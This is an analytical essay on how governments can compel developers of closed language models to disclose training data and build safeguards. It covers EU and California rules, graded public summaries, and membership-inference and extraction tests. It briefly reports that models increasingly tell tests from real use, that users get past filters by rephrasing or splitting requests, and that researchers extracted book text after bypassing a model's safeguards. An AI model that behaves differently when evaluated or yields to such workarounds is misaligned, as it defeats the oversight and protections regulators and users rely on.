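# Disclosure and safety-feature obligations for developers of proprietary language models: how far regulation can reach

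## Closed language models and the duties a government can place on their developers

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous quantity of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies behind them keep the models on their own machines and sell access through a website or through requests sent from other software. A model sold this way is usually called closed, or proprietary. Its developer, the company that trained it, also withholds the training data, most of the internal test results and the records of how people use the model.

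Governments have started to make language model developers disclose some information about their models, and to set rules for the products. California makes developers publish a description of their training data. The European Union can demand documents and inspect models, Illinois will require yearly audits, and China makes companies register public chatbots with a regulator. All of these laws are hardest to apply to closed models, because outsiders have so little information to check a developer's account against.

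### How a model is made, and what stays inside the company

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages, starting with data. Developers copy text from across the internet, license some, pay people to write more and generate still more with existing models. They then delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and sometimes remove passages that contain dangerous knowledge. Only the developer knows which sources it used, in what proportions, and what it removed.

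The next stage is pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Outsiders can only estimate how much computation the run used, but American statutes and bills commonly define a frontier model (one of the most capable general models) as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator may therefore depend on the developer even to learn whether the law applies.

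A freshly pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline to answer them. Developers train it to do both by showing it worked examples, then having it produce answers and rewarding the ones they prefer. Much of the caution that users see in the model comes from this later training, and only the developer fully knows which behaviour it rewarded and what instructions it gave to the people who rated the answers.

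Developers test a model's abilities and dangers before release, and they publish many of the scores. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) graded 13 companies on 100 disclosure criteria and found that outsiders often get too little detail to repeat the tests. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlap with the training data, so a high score could reflect ability or could mean that the training data included the questions.

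When a developer releases a model, the public gets a product built around it, with filters on its inputs and outputs. The developer then sees what people use the product for and what misuse its staff catch. It may also run unreleased models internally, and outsiders know least about those.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and examine the models. This helps researchers, but it reveals less than one might expect, because the weights are not a readable record of the data or the tests. Wan and colleagues gave DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three influential companies with open weights, an average of 30 out of 100, below the average for the whole group. Publishing the weights also reduces the developer's control, because it cannot recall them and users can remove the safeguards. A closed model is harder for outsiders to examine, but every request passes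 through machines that the developer runs or has chosen, so an order to change or withdraw the model can take effect for all its users.

### Four duties

A government can order a developer to publish information or to report it to a regulator that must keep it secret. It can also order the developer to let outside examiners inspect the data, the model or the company's records, and to add or change features of the product, such as a filter for dangerous requests or a mark that identifies machine-made images.

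A single statute can impose several kinds of duty on developers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

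To see the differences, suppose people suspect that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that possibility.

Under a duty to publish, readers would learn that the developer had examined biological risk, roughly how it had done so, and, in outline, why it judged the remaining danger acceptable. They would not get the test questions or the model's best answers, and they should not, since those could help an attacker. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would let developers redact parts of their published reports for public safety, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The public would gain a statement on the record that other scientists can criticise and a court can later compare with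 the facts.

A confidential report could contain the rest: the scores, comments from the biologists who did the testing, and cases where a user got past the filters. Officials could compare several companies' results, which no single company can do. But they would still be reading each developer's own account, which would include no results from novices if the company never tested the model with them.

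With enough access, outside examiners could test what the model can produce with its filters switched off, and read internal records to see whether staff had raised concerns. Even a clean result would leave some doubt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and that performance in tests does not reliably predict what happens outside them.

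A duty to build safeguards addresses the hazard directly. The government might require a filter on questions about dangerous pathogens or checks on who may use the model for laboratory work, or order the company to withhold the model. It can do this without anyone knowing exactly how dangerous the model is, which is an advantage when the evidence is poor. But users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. A regulator that knows nothing about the model will also have trouble deciding which safeguard to require, so in practice this duty depends on information that one of the other duties has to supply.

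### Power, checking and purpose

"Can the government compel this?" runs together three questions, and the answers often differ for the same law.

One question is whether the government has the legal power to impose a duty. In the United States, an order to publish is an order to speak, and the First Amendment limits such orders. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training-data law, AB 2013, as it took effect. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, and by June the case was before an appeals court. An order to tell a regulator the same facts privately, or to install a filter, faces different legal obstacles. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its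 headquarters, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined solely for refusing a request for information.

Compliance with some duties is much easier to check than with others. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses a certain request, although Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, that companies' terms of service often forbid such safety research and that researchers risk a ban for it. If a developer publishes a list of training sources, a reader without the data has no direct way to tell whether the list is complete. Checking also requires enough staff. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff of the AI Office, the Commission's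 enforcement body for these models, too small for the work and recommended at least 160 supervisors by 2030.

Complying with a law may not achieve the law's purpose. Illinois's new law makes developers write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then pay for an independent audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the auditors as confirming that the company has kept to its own standards. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass every year. Even if the law survives any challenge and auditors can check compliance, the public may be no safer. Conversely, a poorly verified disclosure may do some good because employees know that a false statement would be illegal, even though no outsider could prove it false.

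### The main instruments

Seven laws and proposals account for most of the discussion. "Build" in the table includes orders to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Status | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | California | In force since January 2026; on appeal as of June 2026 | Publish |
| SB 53 | California | Enacted 2025 | Publish, report |
| RAISE Act | New York | Enacted, later amended | Publish, report |
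| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed July 2026; in force from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Publish, report, admit |
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | European Union | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Publish, report, admit, build |
| FRONTIER Act | United States (federal) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Publish, report, admit, build |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | China | In force since August 2023 | Report, build |

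The three state laws on frontier models share one template, with similar definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so a court ruling on one would probably bear on the others. The FRONTIER Act would displace much of these laws. It went to committee in the House of Representatives the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

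Illinois and the EU differ much more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalty in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A large developer could treat the Illinois maximum as a minor business expense, though it would presumably still want to avoid the bad publicity.

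### The general case for and against compulsion

The argument for compulsion starts from the fact that developers hold most of the evidence about the risks they create and have not volunteered enough of it. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and they do not expect market forces to bring improvement on many of the most opaque topics. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the criteria, added new companies, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies. But some of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI developers with energy companies, which understood the climate effects of their products better than the public did and did not fully share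 what they knew. As a precedent for requiring safety features, they cite the seat belt. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in new cars from 1968 over the industry's opposition, and the US road-safety agency credits them with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. On this view, waiting for companies to act voluntarily would leave the public exposed to risks that it cannot see and did not agree to.

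However, the harms of compulsion are fairly certain and some are permanent, while the benefits are often guesswork. Bommasani and colleagues list five harms. Privacy suffers if disclosure exposes the personal information that fills training data and chat logs. Security suffers if a description of a model's weaknesses reaches people who would exploit them. Trade secrets lose their value on publication, and a later court victory cannot make them secret again. Freedom of expression suffers when the state dictates what a company must say about its own work, most of all on disputed subjects. Innovation slows when engineers have to spend time writing reports. An opponent can also argue that nobody yet knows which disclosures or safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting too early may produce ineffective or even harmful rules, although it weighs this against the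 danger of waiting. A government that legislates now may write into law forms and tests that the technology soon makes pointless.

Bommasani and colleagues answer each of the five objections, arguing generally that the industry's disclosure practices are so immature that it could disclose more with little or no harm to other interests. Most of the information they want contains nothing personal. Developers can describe risks in general terms and give details of a specific flaw first to those who can fix it. Publishing facts that competitors already know does little commercial harm, and developers can give the more sensitive ones to the government. Courts are more likely to uphold a demand for plain facts than one for opinions. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

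This is convincing for modest duties to publish, and IBM's score of 95 in the 2025 index is some evidence for it, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so generally disclose more. The replies get weaker as the duty gets heavier. As Bommasani and colleagues state, sending trade secrets to the government is low-risk only if the government can protect them. An agency holding the secrets of every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. Giving examiners access to chat logs also raises a privacy problem that publishing a summary does not. The reply on innovation, that the company already has the information, doesn't apply to a duty to build safety features. The seat belt is a poor comparison here too, because it doesn't stop a car from carrying people, whereas a filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also turn away some vaccine researchers.

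## Public summaries of training data

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a description of the data they used to train their models. This is about the lightest disclosure duty possible, because the developer writes the description itself and can leave out most of its commercial secrets. For the same reason, the description may be of little use, though that depends largely on what the reader wants to find out.

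### What different readers need

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish five levels of data transparency. At the lowest level, the developer describes the dataset's size, the kinds of sources it draws on, how it was cleaned, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. At the next level, the developer also describes the supply chain, including how it collected or bought the data, from which vendors, under what licences, and what it paid the people who labelled the data.

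The remaining levels give outsiders some access to the data itself. With a membership query, they can submit a document, such as a book or web page, and learn whether it was in the training data. Partial access lets them see a sample of the data or some of its component datasets, and full access lets them see all of it.

Shen and colleagues then worked out the minimum disclosure each aim requires. The table gives their results for four aims and adds how much disclosure AB 2013 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models require. Test contamination means that test questions appear in the training data.

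| Aim | Question | Least disclosure that would answer it | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Did the developer license its data? | Supply-chain description | In part |
| Copyright | Is this work in the data? | Membership query | No |
| Personal data | Does the data include personal information? | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions | Yes in California, in part in the EU |
| Personal data | Is this person in the data? | Membership query | No |
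| Data quality | Did the developer use varied sources and clean them? | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions | Mostly |
| Data quality | Does the data represent the people the model will serve? | Partial access (a large random sample) or full access | No |
| Test contamination | Did the developer keep test questions out? | Dataset description | Not specifically |
| Test contamination | Is this test question in the data? | Membership query | No |

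Descriptions of training data can answer general questions, but anyone asking about a particular work or person needs at least a membership query, which checks whether specific material is in the data. Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires developers to offer one. California legislators have considered a similar requirement. Under the February 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), copyright owners could sue a developer that did not give them a list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever was greater.

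Membership queries are costly to provide and may reveal how a developer builds its datasets. It is also often unclear what counts as being in the data. For example, a developer may have collected a dozen pages that quote an essay at length without ever copying the essayist's website. Nobody can confirm the developer's answer without seeing the data.

Even full disclosure cannot achieve some aims. A representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model, and a developer can get a fairly unbiased model from a skewed dataset by giving the rarer examples more weight. Transparency also will not protect the people who made copyrighted work if courts decide that training on it is fair use, as Shen and colleagues point out.

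### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. The developer must post documentation on its website before releasing a system and before each substantial modification. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, so a company that adapts somebody else's model may have to publish too. Training includes testing, validating and fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), according to the definition in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*.

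Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics that the developer's "high-level summary" must cover. Four concern the history of the data: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer collected and first used it. Five concern the contents: the number of data points, their types, and whether the data includes intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information (statistics about groups of customers). The developer must also explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why it cleaned or altered them, and whether it used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

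Three kinds of system are exempt: those whose only purpose is security and integrity, those that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. None of these exemptions would cover a general chatbot.

A developer can satisfy much of the list in a few words, because six of the twelve topics begin with "whether" and the number of data points can be a general range. The most informative topic is the sources or owners of the data, but the legislature did not say how precisely a developer must identify them. Conventus Law notes that the statute does not define "high-level" and has no provision on trade secrets, which gives a cautious company reason to stay vague.

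PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized, with nothing specific about individual datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found Anthropic's more structured than OpenAI's and expected other developers to model theirs on these early examples. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law's stated purpose was to let consumers compare competing systems, which is hard when the disclosures have no common form.

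AB 2013 also names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to use California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under that law only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose. Losing money because the developer trained on their work is not enough. If they win, they can get restitution or a court order, but not the penalty. An honest disclosure could also give evidence to people who want to sue over copyright or privacy, where the sums are much larger, so a developer with something to hide might rationally risk the small penalty.

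### The EU's form

Developers in the EU have to fill in a form that publicly summarizes their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the form into general information, data sources and data processing.

The general section identifies the developer and the model, and gives the amount of each kind of data as one of three ranges. For text, the top range is anything over 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a developer that used 11 trillion and one that used 100 trillion would report the same range.

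The section on sources is the longest, and the detail required varies a good deal:

- Developers must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type (text or images, for instance) that they used. They can describe smaller ones in general terms.
- For data licensed from rights holders, they state only whether they have such agreements and what types of data these cover. The Commission's reasoning is that the rights holders signed the agreements and already know.
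- They name private datasets from other third parties only if the public already knows of them.
- For material they scraped from the web themselves, they name their crawlers (the programs that copy web pages), give the collection period and list the internet domains from which they took the most content. The list must cover the top 10 percent of domains, or for small companies the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
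- They say whether they trained on data from their users, and name any model on the market that they used to generate synthetic data.

In the last section, the developer explains how it respected copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content.

Developers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources or any individual work. The AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not technically detailed, and the Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for accepting broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed. That criticism is fair for researchers, but the list of domains matters more to rights holders than the totals. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*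 reports uncertainty about how much that list has to cover.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They must update a summary when they train the model on more data. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum fine described earlier, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. In California, at $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to commit 6,000 violations to reach $15 million. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission longer to act. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years.

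The AI Office has a form to check developers' answers against and a penalty big enough to matter to large companies. But it checks only whether the developer has completed the form properly, and the Commission says it will not check whether a developer used specific content. Anyone who wants to know whether their work was used has to rely on what the developer wrote.

### An illustrator looks for her drawings

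Suppose an illustrator has posted her drawings on her own website and on a portfolio site that thousands of artists use. She wants to know whether OpenAI used any of the drawings to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

An illustrator who wants to know whether OpenAI trained on her drawings might start with the company's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all its systems in under 300 words. OpenAI writes that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright" and that its datasets contain images, but it doesn't name any dataset, owner or website. Copyright covers a drawing from the moment it is made, so she learns practically nothing about whether her work was used.

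OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the document for the EU, is seven pages long and more helpful. OpenAI used more than a billion images, from public sources, partnerships and synthetic generation. Its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what not to copy. The illustrator can use the file to keep GPTBot off her own site from now on. She also learns that OpenAI may train on what individuals put into ChatGPT, depending on their settings, which matters if she has ever uploaded a sketch.

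Her question remains open, though, because OpenAI fills in the field for the most-scraped domains with categories, such as "document-hosting and sharing services, community and general-interest sites". The portfolio site could belong to one of these. OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that the Commission's notice describes the list as being in "summarised narrative form", but that defence looks weak because the form gives "example.com" as an example entry.

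The entry on public datasets is also odd. OpenAI ticks the box for public image datasets, but the only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and it mentions only text from it. Under the 3 percent rule, a developer can avoid naming any image dataset only if it used at least 34 of them, because with fewer, at least one must exceed the threshold. So either OpenAI used many image datasets that all fell below the threshold, or the images came partly from Common Crawl and the entry omits this, or the list is incomplete, and the illustrator cannot tell which.

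An artist whose drawings are on a portfolio site cannot tell whether the site sold access to them. The form has "yes" and "no" boxes for commercial licences, but OpenAI added one marked "other", ticked it and wrote about "broad partnerships". In its California document, OpenAI says that it began collecting data in about 2018, but for Europe it says that its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that somebody else archived, but OpenAI does not explain it.

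A complete list of domains would have helped her only partly. If it included the portfolio site, she would know that OpenAI had trained on something from that site, perhaps including her drawings. If it did not, her work could still have come from a less-scraped site or from a ready-made public dataset, which the list does not cover. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected works from a domain not on the list. Such a request about her own website would be close to a membership query, but answering it is voluntary.

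She could also complain to the AI Office. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office has opened a complaint tool and sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026.

Disclosures from other leading developers are no more helpful. Anthropic's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, lists sources such as "Publicly available information via the Internet" and "Datasets that we obtain through commercial agreements with third party businesses". *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. It also criticises Anthropic for writing in its EU summaries that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which leaves the rest undated. xAI, which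 is challenging AB 2013 in court, did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in the section of its Grok summary on removing illegal content.

### How researchers grade the summaries

The researchers at Trinity worked with a colleague at Mozilla to grade the EU summaries systematically. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the form into 242 checks. The developer's name and contact details, for example, are separate checks. An assessor scores each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. These scores are then averaged to give two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether people could act on the information.

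In January 2026, a team grading public summaries of training data found only four, all from small or open projects, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33 and 25 percent. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". In March, the same team reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article for Tech Policy Press, that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not published a summary.

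By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, the researchers had found 39. By early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which they had graded 64. Some of the grades were:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
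| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

The timing suggests that the threat of fines prompted more companies to publish summaries than the legal duty itself did. The duty had applied to new models for months before the largest companies published anything. Some of the growth must reflect new releases, but coincidence is unlikely to explain why so many companies finished their summaries around the date when fines could begin.

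The grades are researchers' judgements and have no legal force. In some ways they are stricter than the law, since Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward developers that volunteer more. A company could therefore comply fully with the law and still lose marks. The grades also favour simple datasets, because sections that do not apply are left out of the average. Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data, had little to disclose and scored well. Reasons like this partly explain why small open developers ranked highest, though many of them were also plainly more forthcoming. One assessor scored each of the first summaries and another then checked the scores, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately. The assessors could not see the training data, so a detailed but false summary might get an A.

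The researchers also list 46 models that they think need a summary but have none that they could find. Google accounts for 14 of these. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and some of the entries are debatable. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers accept that Sol might not need its own if it is built on Luna. They may also have missed some summaries, because several developers put theirs on pages that are hard to find. Those pages fall short of the Commission's notice, which calls for publication in a clearly visible place.

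### Whether disclosure changes what developers do

A law could get every summary published without changing what data developers collect. There is little evidence on whether it would. The best record of disclosure over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition is by Wan and colleagues. Its average score rose from 37 to 58 in 2024, then lost most of that gain in 2025, as described earlier.

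The rise and fall seem to have depended largely on how willing companies were to take part. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and every company they had also graded the year before disclosed new information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30 percent did in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while IBM and Writer improved. Training data was among the most opaque topics in all three years. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on the resources that go into a model, including data, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions before they buy.

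This is a reasonable argument for making disclosure mandatory, because companies can withdraw voluntary disclosure whenever it stops suiting them. But the index came out in December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and before the EU could impose fines, so it cannot show what those laws achieve. A good score also does not guarantee compliance, since IBM scored highest but four of its Granite models are on the list of models without an EU summary.

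Advocates of data disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues argue that the comparison should worry them. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 percent of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to check labels. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Both agencies employ many scientists, and anyone can buy food and send it to a laboratory, which no shopper can do with a training dataset.

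Labels can also change conduct for the worse. After the United States required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring it unnecessarily was less risky than missing it. Developers have the same incentive to use a statement like OpenAI's that its data "may include personal information." The statement is almost certainly true, and it protects the company if someone finds personal information later. Every competitor can use it too, which leaves consumers no basis for choosing between them. Shen and colleagues note that consumers may have no real alternative anyway if all the leading developers train on as much of the internet as they can get.

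This evidence shows that poorly enforced labels are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that labels are useless. Shen and colleagues see signs of stricter enforcement in Mexico. They also think disclosure should be aimed at journalists, academics, non-profit groups and others who can interpret it for the public. Consumers ignore most of what companies disclose to them, but a reporter needs to find only one false statement, and a rights holder has money at stake. Competitors can also challenge misleading claims, as the juice company POM Wonderful did when it sued Coca-Cola over claims about pomegranate juice.

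The researchers in Dublin are an example of such readers. They went through dozens of documents that hardly any chatbot users will ever open, and the press reported their findings. Their influence on developers is less clear. They offered to discuss their findings with the first four developers to publish summaries, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote their paper. That team promised to take the criticism into account, though its later summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a slightly lower transparency grade.

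Even expert readers need specific information. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' comments, and the researchers found nothing about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary that was relevant to the dispute. With a proper list of domains, any publisher or website could look itself up in a minute, without technical help. The form already requires such a list, so the AI Office could insist on one without a new law.

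## Checking whether a training-data disclosure is true

A complete list of domains would help rights holders only if it were true, and the AI Office does not check whether it is. A summary can be false because it lists data the developer never used or omits data the developer did use.

A false listing is easier to catch than an omission. If a developer says it trained on a certain news archive, a checker can obtain the archive and look for signs of it in the model. Someone who suspects that a developer left out a collection of pirated books has to guess which collection, find a copy and test for it, and failed guesses don't rule out other collections. Shen and colleagues therefore consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has reported everything. The risk of copyright suits also gives developers more reason to omit data they used than to list data they didn't.

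Some claims can't be checked through the model, such as whether people agreed to the use of their data or what the workers who labelled it earned. For these, Shen and colleagues expect regulators to depend on complaints from workers and data vendors who know the truth.

Rights holders have the advantage of knowing what to look for. A novelist can test whether a model was trained on her novel, and researchers have developed two ways to do this.

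### Membership inference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the text in the training data, so the model should assign slightly higher probabilities to a document from that data than to a similar document from elsewhere. In the simplest form of membership inference, the checker runs a document through the model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities. If the average is above a chosen threshold, the checker concludes that the document was in the training data.

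Some text, such as a standard legal notice, is so easy to predict that it will score well in almost any model, even one that wasn't trained on it. Stronger versions of the test correct for this with reference models, which the checker trains on similar data, some with the document and some without it. The checker then sees which group's scores are closer to the suspect model's.

Using reference models to test whether a document was in a model's training data takes a lot of computing power and still doesn't work very well. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the test scored a randomly chosen training document higher than a randomly chosen outside document, where guessing would give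 50 percent. Under typical training conditions the figure never reached 70 percent, and for the largest model it was about 55 percent.

Some earlier studies had reported better results, but many compared documents from before a model's cutoff date with documents from after it. Software can often tell old text from new by its topics and style, without using the model at all. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by assembling 7,814 pairs of similar documents and choosing one from each pair at random. They added the chosen documents to a late stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their reference model was the institute's own version, which was trained on otherwise identical data and was therefore a better reference than any real checker would have.

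Even so, the test caught only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had seen once, with the threshold set to flag 1 percent of unused documents by mistake. Adjusting for how much each document's score varied raised this to 8.8 percent. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6 percent. These rates may not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger, because Hayes and colleagues found no steady relationship between a model's size and how well the test worked.

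### Why a flagged document is probably innocent

Suppose a developer used 1 percent of the documents on a list of 10,000. Suppose also that a test correctly flags 10 percent of the used documents, which is better than Banaei and colleagues' refined result, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the unused ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Unused | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
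| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Only 10 of the 109 flagged documents, about 9 percent, were in the training data. False alarms outnumber correct flags because far more documents were unused than used. At a detection rate of 3.8 percent, the share of flagged documents that were in the training data falls to about 4 percent.

A negative result is even less informative. Of the 9,891 documents that the test did not flag, 90 were in the training data. That is 0.9 percent, compared with 1 percent before the test, so a developer could hardly cite a negative result as proof that it had not trained on a document.

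The test is more useful to someone who already has good grounds for suspicion. If half the documents on the list were in the data, about 79 percent of flagged documents would be true cases at Banaei and colleagues' 3.8 percent detection rate. The test also works much better on repeated documents. It detected 6 percent of scientific papers that the model had been trained on once, 41 percent of those repeated four times and 79 percent of those repeated eight times, although these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

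Testing a whole collection works even better, because the small differences add up. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents. A newspaper with thousands of articles can therefore test a disclosure much more reliably than an essayist with one essay. But the newspaper would need similar articles that the developer certainly did not use, and those may be hard to find. In the same study, training also raised the probability the model assigned to scientific papers that had been held out, because it had trained on similar ones. This rise was larger than the additional rise from including a paper in training. Someone who chose the comparison articles carelessly could therefore conclude that a developer had used a newspaper's articles when it had actually used a rival's.

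All this assumes that the checker can see the token probabilities. Developers of closed models often don't provide them, so a regulator might have to demand them before anyone could run the test.

### Getting the text back out

The other approach is extraction, in which the checker tries to make the model reproduce the document. The checker typically gives the model a passage from the document and compares the continuation with the original. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) reports that researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because a shorter match could be a coincidence.

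Successful extraction is far stronger evidence than a probability score, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce long passages of a book by chance. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. It recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 76.8 and 70.3 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without having to bypass any. But Harry Potter is unusually easy to extract because copies and quotations of it are so widespread. Across the eleven copyrighted books tested, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less.

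A text may have been in the training data even if a checker can't extract it from the model. A model memorises only some of its training data, and a checker can't always extract the memorised text. Safeguards can also block extraction. GPT-4.1 produced only 4 percent of the Harry Potter book, but it refused to continue after the first chapter, so the low score is weak evidence of how much it had memorised. Membership inference also doesn't reliably identify the texts that extraction misses, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the documents it detected and those they could extract.

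Extracting a book's text from a model also doesn't show whether the developer copied the book itself or only pages that quote it. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word even though those passages were not in their training data.

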